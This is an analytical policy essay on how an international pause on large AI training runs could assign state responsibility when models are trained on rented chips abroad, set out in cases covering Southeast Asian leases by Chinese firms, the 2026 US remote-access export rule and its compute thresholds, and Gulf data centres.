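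In a pause, A would have trouble arguing that it learned of a run only when a minister did. What an official knows normally counts as known to the state, so B could say that A's time to act began when a junior inspector read the report. MIRI's draft treaty gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Services Australia took almost exactly that long to read one email and confirm what it described.

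Stopping the run is the urgent step, because each further day adds computation equal to about 3.5 percent of the limit. A can order the data centre to cut off the customer and check that the chips are idle. If A needs three days, the run ends at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company has still committed a breach, but A tried to limit it.

Stopping the training run does not get rid of the model. Training programs regularly save copies of the weights, so the company has had a model above the limit since day 29. A has to find the copies, including backups elsewhere, and keep staff from using them. In the United States, the Commerce Department can quickly require a licence to export a particular item by sending the company a letter. But American export rules generally do not cover published material, so A must secure the weights before anyone posts them.

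If A discovers the run before B does, it should tell B at once, even if it does not yet know who approved the run. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had been wrong to wait for more facts. Before the hearing, it reported a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. A pause could treat governments the same way, since a government that expects the same penalty whether or not it reports a breach has a reason to keep quiet.

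Punishment takes longer, but A can open an investigation within days. It can punish only what it has already outlawed, as Australia found, and a pause member that had not outlawed such runs would be in breach for failing to do so. If A prosecuted late or feebly, it would be responsible for that failure, but the run would not become A's act. A US–Mexican claims commission drew this distinction in 1925, in a case where Mexican police had been slow to pursue the man who shot and killed Byron Janes, an American mine manager. The commission held Mexico responsible for its poor pursuit rather than for the killing, and awarded the family $12,000.

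If A does these things promptly and its earlier rules were reasonable, the company, not A, is responsible for the breach under an attribution or due-diligence rule. B may still dislike the result, because nobody can take away the experience A's company gained from the run.

### A government that keeps the model

Once A has seized the weights, it holds a model trained with twice the compute that anyone else may lawfully use. Its defence ministry will want to try the model. A can truthfully say that it never asked for the training run, and it can prosecute the company's directors while its own officials use the model.

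A state that clearly adopts private conduct as its own becomes responsible for it. The International Law Commission discusses the capture of Adolf Eichmann, a leading organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina in 1960. Israel's foreign minister described the captors as a volunteer group, though they were Israeli agents. Israel kept Eichmann and later tried and executed him. The UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, and the two countries declared the matter closed in August 1960. The Commission concluded that when it is doubtful whether a state directed an act, the state's later adoption of the act can resolve the doubt.

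A would probably be more discreet. It could condemn the run in public and use the model in secret, and B would then struggle to show that A had clearly adopted the run as its own, as the rule requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because it also forbids members to "retain" chemical weapons. If police seize sarin from a private chemist, the state cannot add it to an arsenal, though a member may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as protective research.

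A pause could copy both parts. It could forbid members to possess or use a model trained above the limit, whoever trained it, with an exception for testing under joint supervision. The exception would have to be narrow, because a laboratory can use a strong model's answers to train a smaller one within the limit, and A's firms can learn from test results which methods worked. A could also hold a sealed copy as evidence until the trial ends and then delete it in front of B's inspectors, though they could not be sure that it was the last copy.

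With such a clause, B would not need to prove who ordered the run or when A learned of it. If a ministry in A used the model on day 75, that use would be A's own breach.

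## Chinese companies training on rented chips in Southeast Asia

A's task becomes harder if its company trains abroad. Chinese companies have had a strong reason to do that since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions stopped suppliers from shipping the best chips to Chinese companies, but it was much less clear whether they also stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia.

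There was no pause for these companies to break, and much of what they did was probably lawful. But their leases have the same structure as the run in C: a home state, a host state and a supplier state each hold part of the evidence.

### Reported and confirmed training abroad

The Wall Street Journal described one such lease in June 2025 without naming the company. It reported that in early March four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began checking customers more closely, it reportedly set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore holding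 company as its parent.

Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 300 of them would hold about 2,400 chips. If the chips were H100s and ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and pass the invented case's limit of 10²⁵ in about four months.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. In July 2025 it began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. The requirement was made under the Strategic Trade Act, which Malaysia passed some years after the Khan network's exposure. The permit may keep chips from going on to China, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from training a model on chips in Malaysia and taking the model home on a hard drive. In November 2026 the trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose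 their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The largest Chinese firms appear to train in the region too. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, on capacity leased from owners outside China. The practice had reportedly grown since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

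ByteDance's reported dealings with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, are on a different scale. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for ByteDance to use about 500 Nvidia systems, containing some 36,000 B200 chips, which Aolani would install in Malaysia. The B200 is newer than the H100 and more than twice as fast. Because the report describes a plan, it is weak evidence that anyone has trained a model on those chips.

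Less is certain about Moonshot, the Beijing company that published the Kimi K3 model. Outsiders cannot tell from the published model where it was trained, so they would need records from Moonshot or a data centre. Moonshot has reportedly approached data centres in Europe, but that does not establish that it leased capacity there.

US and Chinese officials have confirmed the general practice but no particular training run, and neither government named a model, customer or data centre. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) justified its new rule by citing the growing use of American computing power through data centres in third countries. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule interferes in "normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access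 to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS, which runs American export controls, told cloud companies for years that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. But in May 2025 it warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

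The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. The same requirement covers re-exporting the chips or transferring them within a country. American controls apply to Nvidia's chips even though Taiwanese factories make them, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a controlled chip stays controlled when it is put into a foreign-made server.

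A distributor that wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway must first find out who will use them. A customer counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 restricted countries and Macau, among them China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia. Where the parent is registered does not matter. ByteDance's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Beijing, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

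The Malaysian company in the 2025 report is a harder case because it had local directors and an offshore parent, and tracing its shareholders might have led no further than that parent. BIS tells exporters to ask about "direct or indirect ownership or control", and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes this to mean that control can matter even when ownership does not lead back to China. If so, a Chinese company that ran the Malaysian one by contract would probably still trigger the rule.

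The distributor must also look beyond the data centre's own customers, because the rule covers access "to or for" a restricted company and BIS interprets "for" broadly. The licence requirement applies if a Singaporean customer trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a Chinese company. Taken literally, the condition on providing models could cover a French laboratory that trains in Norway and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai. BIS may not intend that, and companies are likely to raise the question in their comments.

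The licence requirement applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance, which is BIS's measure of computing power. The distributor has to add up access at separate sites if they are "linked data centers", meaning that they share work over a network and operate as one pool. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to ByteDance therefore exceed the threshold together, though neither does alone. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the count covers what restricted companies receive, which suggests that two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would also be counted together. Katten's summary refers to "a" restricted company, which could mean that each customer is counted separately, so this point may need clarifying.

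The distributor needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in American export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. The distributor is supposed to ask the Norwegian data centre how it checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the distributor knows. National Law Review calls the silence a red flag that the distributor must resolve before shipping anything. This resembles the trade-law practice of deciding on the facts available, except that the silence counts against a private seller and not against the government that might be behind it.

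If the data centre starts renting to a Chinese company above the threshold after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer (in-country)" that needs its permission, even if the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, including an operator that took no part in the original export. WilmerHale adds that data centres run by American companies get no exemption.

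Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift, so the requirement looks more like a threat to restrict future chip supplies than a ban on the current lease.

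BIS says an older, stricter rule already covers some of these leases. Since before November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In BIS's view, this has always covered a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. Nvidia seems to have taken the threshold seriously. It told data centre operators in early November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A Chinese tenant using 40 percent of a very large data centre would be outside the older rule and well within the new one.

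An exception that could matter to ByteDance waives the licence requirement if the computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system", which ranks products or videos for users, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text or images don't qualify. Katten notes that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict the exception, because it gives existing recommender leases only 90 days. An exception like this would be hard to enforce under a pause, since chips that rank videos by day can train a language model at night, and only someone monitoring the workload would notice.

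BIS added a second control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies no matter who rents the chips. It considers these countries likely transit points for smuggling, so advanced chips going there need a licence unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter files monthly reports. (The United Arab Emirates has its own licence terms.) BIS will decide applications case by case, based partly on how good each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates. Europe is not on this list, so a European data centre that rented to Moonshot would face only the worldwide rule.

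Washington does not intend these export controls as a pause. Since January 2026, BIS has also considered licensing sales of chips of roughly the H100's class to buyers in China. The conditions in the Federal Register include limiting shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requiring the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. So a Chinese company might get a licence for chips at home while a data centre in Malaysia was refused one for renting it similar chips. Training at home would be better for a pause, because China would then be both the home state and the host state and could not say that the data centre was outside its reach.

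### How much training fits under the threshold

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,824. A Chinese company can therefore rent up to 758 H100s without crossing the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which fits the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000.

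At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they perform 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, which gives the following times.

| Training run | Size | Time on 758 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 4 months |
| The limit in the invented case | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 13 months |

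A company could therefore break a pause set at 10²⁴ in less than six weeks without anyone needing an American licence under the data centre rule. The rule gives better protection at 10²⁵, because the run would take more than a year and others would have time to notice it. BIS chose a number that suits its own purpose of holding back large-scale Chinese training, and WilmerHale considers it low. Under the rules BIS has just rescinded, an exporter could have sent more than twice that much computing power as a low-volume order without a licence.

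The mismatch arises because the rule limits how fast a company can compute, while a training cap limits its total computation. A small cluster can therefore exceed any cap if it runs long enough. To make a 10²⁴ FLOP run take at least a year on unlicensed chips, negotiators would have to lower the threshold to about 80 H100s, or 1.3 million TPP. MIRI's draft treaty is stricter and monitors any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

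Numerical precision also changes the result. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers. A company that did the same on 758 chips, at the same 40 percent of peak speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 19 days. If a cap counted every operation equally, a company using 8-bit numbers would reach it sooner, even though each operation does less work. Negotiators should decide in advance how to count these operations.

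A company could also split its leases among data centres. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten data centres with no shared network, none of the leases would exceed the threshold, and an inspector who knew only their sizes would see nothing that needed a licence. The company could not easily train one big model that way, but it could train ten models of 10²⁴ FLOP each in about 42 days. The restrictions on Southeast Asia help, since new chips going to Malaysia need a licence in any quantity, but they don't apply to chips that arrived earlier.

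The 90-day transition seems harmless for a cluster at the threshold, which could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. But the 36,000 B200s in the reported Aolani plan would have about 1.3 billion TPP, more than a hundred times the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days and about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If negotiators gave existing leases a similar grace period at the start of a pause, a company could finish a run far above the limit before the period ended.

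### Doubts about the legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this covers renting out a chip as a service, especially since BIS had long advised cloud companies that it did not. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which makes it easy for opponents to argue that BIS lacked the power it now claims. VOA reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it has not become law and will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January.

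The doubt probably affects some parts of the rule more than others. When a distributor ships new chips, BIS is regulating an export, and it has long made export licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Its position is weaker when a foreign data centre that already has its chips signs a new Chinese customer, because only the customer's data crosses a border. Calling this a transfer within the country stretches the word "transfer". Congress also exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, so a company challenging the rule would need to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether.

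BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement that WilmerHale reads as a sign that government agencies were also divided. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* describes him as the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls against China. Rules that depend this much on who is in favour in Washington may not last, which matters to a treaty partner relying on the United States to control its chips.

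A reciprocal pause would need a firmer legal basis, because a court ruling against BIS would not release the United States from a promise to keep its chips out of forbidden training runs. Congress would have to pass the missing statute, or the United States would have to limit its promise to new exports, where BIS's powers are clearer.

### China's reaction

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual phrase for American law that applies to conduct in other countries. The ministry also said the rule went against understandings between the two sides. The Commerce Ministry said it went against the consensus between Xi and Trump and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

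Beijing then held back. Three days after BIS released the rule, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China could have retaliated, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An economist quoted there thought that Beijing would prefer to negotiate with friendlier parts of the administration before the G20 summit, because new mineral controls would end the trade truce.

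Beijing's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is not entirely consistent. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, and it suspended them a month later. Beijing also has practical reasons to dislike the American rule, apart from any objection in principle.

Still, the objection should be less of a problem under a pause. Beijing is complaining that Washington regulates Chinese companies in third countries without China's consent. Under a pause with an ultimate-parent test, Beijing would regulate those companies itself, by agreement, and the United States would do the same for American ones. It is harder to say whether China would still accept American licensing of the chips. It could fairly say that if it is responsible for ByteDance, the United States does not also need to control the company that rents chips to ByteDance.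 Washington would reply that it doesn't trust China to tell it about the rental.

### Companies with a nationality, and governments without blame

The American rule classifies companies as Chinese whether or not the Chinese state was involved in what they did. It treats a private company whose founders have never met an official the same way as a state-owned one. Exporters, data centre operators and others in the supply chain, most of them outside China, have to get the licences and face the penalties. The rule places no duty on the Chinese state, so the state cannot breach it.

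American politicians describe the same conduct differently. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP (Chinese Communist Party), quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the rule "sends a message to the CCP" about loopholes that China had been exploiting for years. A loophole is by definition something the law allowed, and a company's use of one doesn't show that the Party told it to. Under a pause with an attribution rule, a tribunal hearing such an accusation would ask for evidence that the Party had instructed the company.

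The American rule addresses governments only as hosts of the rented chips. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA reports that the department could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. This somewhat resembles a due-diligence duty, but Washington has imposed it on Malaysia and Singapore without their agreement, and can enforce it through trade measures, not through a claim that they broke international law.

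In February 2025 Tan See Leng, a minister, told parliament that Singapore enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral ones. It will still act if a company lies, and that month its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting who would end up with servers bought from American suppliers.

### One lease under the three rules

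Suppose the United States and China have joined a pause that limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and each has promised to prevent its companies from exceeding the limit anywhere. A Beijing company's subsidiary rents 36,000 B200s in Malaysia from a Singaporean cloud provider, in a lease as large as the one reportedly planned for ByteDance. The subsidiary trains a model on them for ten days at 40 percent of peak speed. The run uses about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passes the limit on the fourth day.

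| State | Attribution rule | Due-diligence rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (home) | No, unless it directed the run | Depends on its standing controls over companies abroad | Yes, from the fourth day |
| Malaysia (host), if it joins | No | Depends on what it requires data centres to disclose | Yes, because the run is on its territory |
| Singapore (provider's home), if it joins | No | Depends on whether its duty covers providers | Unclear, because its company trained nothing |
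| United States (supplier) | No, unless licensing the chips is itself forbidden | Depends on its licence decisions | No, unless an American company is the developer |

Under the attribution rule, Washington would look for an order from Beijing and probably not find one. A state-backed investor's reported 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary would not be enough, since the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not treat even outright state ownership as sufficient. Chinese chip policy might give Washington a slightly better argument. In late 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres at home. If officials also told the company to use Nvidia chips abroad instead, that would come close to direction. But a ban on using the chips at home leaves the company free to decide what to train abroad, so the ban fits "state-encouraged" on Healey's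 scale at most.

The speed of the run matters under the due-diligence rule. In the invented case, A had 40 days to act after B's warning. Here the run ends before American intelligence has written its report, so China's response to a warning could be judged only on whether it secures the model. Otherwise, its diligence would be judged on the controls it already had. It could require companies to register foreign leases above a certain size and to report each training run in advance, as MIRI's draft requires domestically. Without such rules, China could hardly claim that it didn't know about the run, since the company's engineers and managers are in Beijing and China restricts the export of some of the data they would train on.

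China would argue that it cannot see everything. A company like ByteDance earns a lot of money outside China, so it could pay for the lease from foreign accounts without any transfer that Chinese banks would notice. Engineers can also start a run remotely from another country. A tribunal would probably accept this defence if a small company had hidden its lease, but a contract worth billions of dollars is much harder to hide.

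Malaysia owes nothing under the pause if it has not joined. The Corfu Channel principle would not create an obligation either, because a training run in Malaysia infringes no right that the United States has against Malaysia. If Malaysia does join, the planned disclosure of processor imports and power use would be a reasonable start. A cluster of 36,000 B200s would draw more than 50 megawatts, which any electricity company would notice. A cluster at the American threshold would draw only about one megawatt before cooling, and in a large data centre its operator could easily pass for an ordinary customer. Malaysia would therefore have to ask what tenants were running as well as how much power they used.

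Singapore's only link to the training run is the company renting out the chips, since the chips are in Malaysia and the developer is Chinese. That company knows who its customers are, so the reporting duties that Baker and colleagues suggest for providers would help here if a pause applied them to each member's cloud companies wherever the servers are. Singapore would then be in breach if it failed to impose those duties, but not for the training run itself.

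The United States is the accuser, but it also has to explain its own part in supplying the chips. If BIS licensed them knowing who would rent them, the United States is in the same position as B was over the chips in C, and the licence is a breach if the pause forbids supplying such runs. If the chips reached Malaysia before November 2026, Washington could say it had since closed the gap. If they arrived later because a distributor ignored a data centre's silence, BIS's rule would be good evidence that the United States had taken care, provided BIS enforced it.

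A strict rule makes this inquiry unnecessary for establishing China's breach. Beijing would object that it was in breach because of American chips in a Malaysian building, and that the supplier had earned money from the lease. It might ask for a rule that also holds the supplier state responsible, but then each government could point to the other's part in the run while neither stopped the next one.

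BIS now requires exporters to keep records of who rents large amounts of computing power abroad, and data centres to apply for a licence to serve Chinese companies, so Washington may hear of a Chinese lease before Beijing does. During a pause, Washington could tell Beijing at once. China would then have to act before the run began, and could not claim afterwards that nobody had told it. If Washington withheld the information until the model was finished, its complaint that China had failed to prevent the run would be much weaker.

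## American laboratories and local developers in the Gulf states

If a Chinese company trains a forbidden model on rented chips in Malaysia, the United States is the accuser, and it controls the supply of chips and can demand records from the companies that sell them. If an American laboratory did the same in Abu Dhabi, China would be the accuser and would have neither advantage. The United States would be both the home state and the supplier state. The host, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would also play a larger part than Malaysia, because companies backed by its rulers own much of the infrastructure and train models themselves.

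### What is running and what is planned

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes two projects that people often confuse. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, its first phase, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

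The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In a report covered by Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, a trade association expected them to start operating before the end of the year. The report listed the country's existing data center capacity as 475.8 megawatts, so this opening would add more than 40 percent.

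Nvidia packs 72 of its GB300 chips into a rack that draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts could supply roughly 100,000 chips if all the power went to the racks. If those chips were about as fast as the B200 and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, they would pass the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in the hypothetical case in about 31 hours.

The war with Iran may change the campus's layout. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so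 dispersal might slow a forbidden run, but it would also make one harder to find.

G42's subsidiary Khazna runs about 60 percent of the UAE's data centre capacity. G42 is building the Stargate cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, according to the partners' 2025 announcement. The partners do not appear to have said who will own the chips. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42's investors include the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which has a $1.5 billion stake and a board seat, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

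When the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025, their governments said they would reserve its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Reuters reported the same month that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government appears to have published that split, so a fifth is only a rough guide to the local share.

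Much less is known about Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, and there is no reliable public figure for its operating capacity. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. The planned capacity is almost six times what all six Gulf states now operate, on Al Bayan's figures. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to each of Humain and G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. On the same assumptions, either batch could perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP within four days.

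### The agreements and rules already in place

Washington and Abu Dhabi have already divided up some of the supervision, though without a pause in mind, and not all the texts are public.

| Instrument | Parties it binds | Duty on a government | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | The two governments, if it is binding at all | The UAE is to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion of chips | In outline |
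| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | The two companies | None | Apparently not |
| US rule of July 2026 on the UAE | Exporters and approved recipients | None on the UAE | Yes |
| US rule of November 2026 on remote access | Exporters and data centre operators | None on the UAE, but it risks American penalties if it tolerates evasion | Yes |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the framework as an agreement between governments, with G42 leading the consortium that builds the data centres. A White House summary mentions the Emirati promises on security rules and diversion. No published term limits the size of a training run. Even if the framework were a binding treaty, the two governments would owe duties only to each other, so China could not complain of a breach.

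Microsoft negotiated its agreement with G42 in consultation with the US and Emirati governments when it invested in 2024. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security conditions, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company could seek damages through arbitration in London. This gives Microsoft a way to enforce the terms without relying on Emirati courts. But it does not make Microsoft an arm of the US government, which does not automatically know what Microsoft's representative on G42's board learns about the company.

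The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the July rule, keeps a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but waives it when the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. Emirati government agencies qualify, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but state-owned companies do not count as agencies. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are approved until 6 April 2027. The list also includes eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle but not Anthropic, and their approval has no expiry date.

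Holland & Knight count the UAE requirement among the changes in the November rule on remote access. Its exception for preapproved entities closely follows the July arrangement. Saudi Arabia has no comparable list of preapproved entities, so Humain still depends on individual licences.

Approval does not limit the size of a training run. Under the July rule, approved recipients remain subject to other controls on how they use the chips and for whom, such as those on weapons work, but these would not normally cover a very large commercial model. If the United States joined a pause and left the list unchanged, an American laboratory could import the chips for a training run that the pause forbids without asking anyone's permission.

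### An American laboratory as a tenant

Suppose the United States and China have each promised to prevent their companies from exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere, and the UAE has not joined. An American laboratory rents the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE and passes the limit on the second day.

Beijing would first have to find out about the training run. In the Malaysian case, American suppliers could ask who was renting the chips, but no Chinese supplier has a reason to ask G42 who is using its chips. Satellite images can show that the data centre is running, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions. Unless the pause required Washington to share its companies' records, Beijing might not learn of the run until the laboratory released the model.

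To hold Washington responsible under the attribution rule, Beijing would point out that Trump attended the unveiling of the campus, that his government approved the chips, and that he has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". These facts are evidence of encouragement, but they do not show that an official ordered the training run. The International Court of Justice required more than encouragement even when Washington was arming and financing the contras. Washington would reply that the laboratory chose its own project, and it would probably win the argument unless the Pentagon had commissioned the model.

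The due-diligence claim is much stronger. The laboratory and Oracle, which would help operate the cluster, both have their headquarters in the United States, so American officials could require them to hand over records without asking the UAE. Washington could also have made approval for chips conditional on advance notice of every large run. Beijing would quote Trump's claim in November that he could stop American companies building data centres abroad, and Washington would then find it hard to argue that he could do nothing about a training run.

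Because the run passes the limit in 31 hours, a tribunal would judge Washington on the controls it already had, as it would judge China over the Malaysian lease. Washington would have a reasonable defence if it had required advance reports, checked them and prosecuted companies that lied, but this laboratory had lied convincingly. G42's ownership of the building would add little to that defence, because an American company operates the machines.

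Under a strict rule, the United States answers as soon as the run crosses the limit. It could dispute only the size of the run or the identity of the developer. The developer's identity might be arguable if G42's engineers had trained the model jointly with the tenant. The laboratory's own nationality is clear under the ultimate-parent test, though, even if Emirati funds hold shares in it.

### A developer that the Emirati state owns

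Now suppose the developer is Emirati, the chips are American and the UAE is still outside the pause. The UAE has broken no promise, whoever ordered the run. (If it joined, an order might be easier to prove than in Washington or Beijing, since the national security adviser chairs G42, though a tribunal would have to decide in which role he had given it.)

China has a poor case against the United States under the attribution rule, because American officials neither own the developer nor run its projects. China also could not rely on Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, which in some circumstances prohibits a state from helping another commit a wrongful act, because the UAE has committed none. The United States itself approved the chip sales, but that would be a breach only if the pause restricted such sales, as MIRI's draft does.

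The reach of the due-diligence rule also depends on how the promise is worded. A promise by the United States to control "its companies" does not cover G42, which is Emirati. If the United States had also promised to take reasonable steps to keep its chips out of forbidden training runs, China would have a claim. The strength of that claim would depend on which Emirati body trained the model.

- If the defence ministry did, Beijing could say that Washington had approved it indefinitely and set no limit on training.
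- If G42 did, Washington could point to the expiry date in April and to the conditions it had placed on earlier sales.
- If another state-owned company did, Washington would normally have had to license its chips individually, unless the company rented them from G42. It is doubtful that a tenant who never receives a chip counts as an "end user" under the July rule, because American officials long treated renting out computing power as something other than an export.

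One unclear case is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that trains the Falcon models. The rule approves "government agencies of the UAE", which may or may not include the institute, because it belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates in the federation.

Washington would reply that it supervises the Gulf more closely than most places. According to the July rule, an American export control officer works in the UAE with local authorities. But Beijing could answer that the officer looks for diverted goods and has no instructions to look for training runs. Reasonable steps would probably have to include a reporting threshold for large runs as well as checks on where the chips went.

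Under a strict rule the United States does not answer at all, unless the pause extends the rule to supplier states.

G42 could also change nationality. Under the July rule, its approval lapses in April unless it and Core42 "become U.S. companies" or obtain fresh authorisation. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that American export control experts could not say whether it meant incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake, or something in between, such as putting the sensitive parts under a separate American-controlled board.

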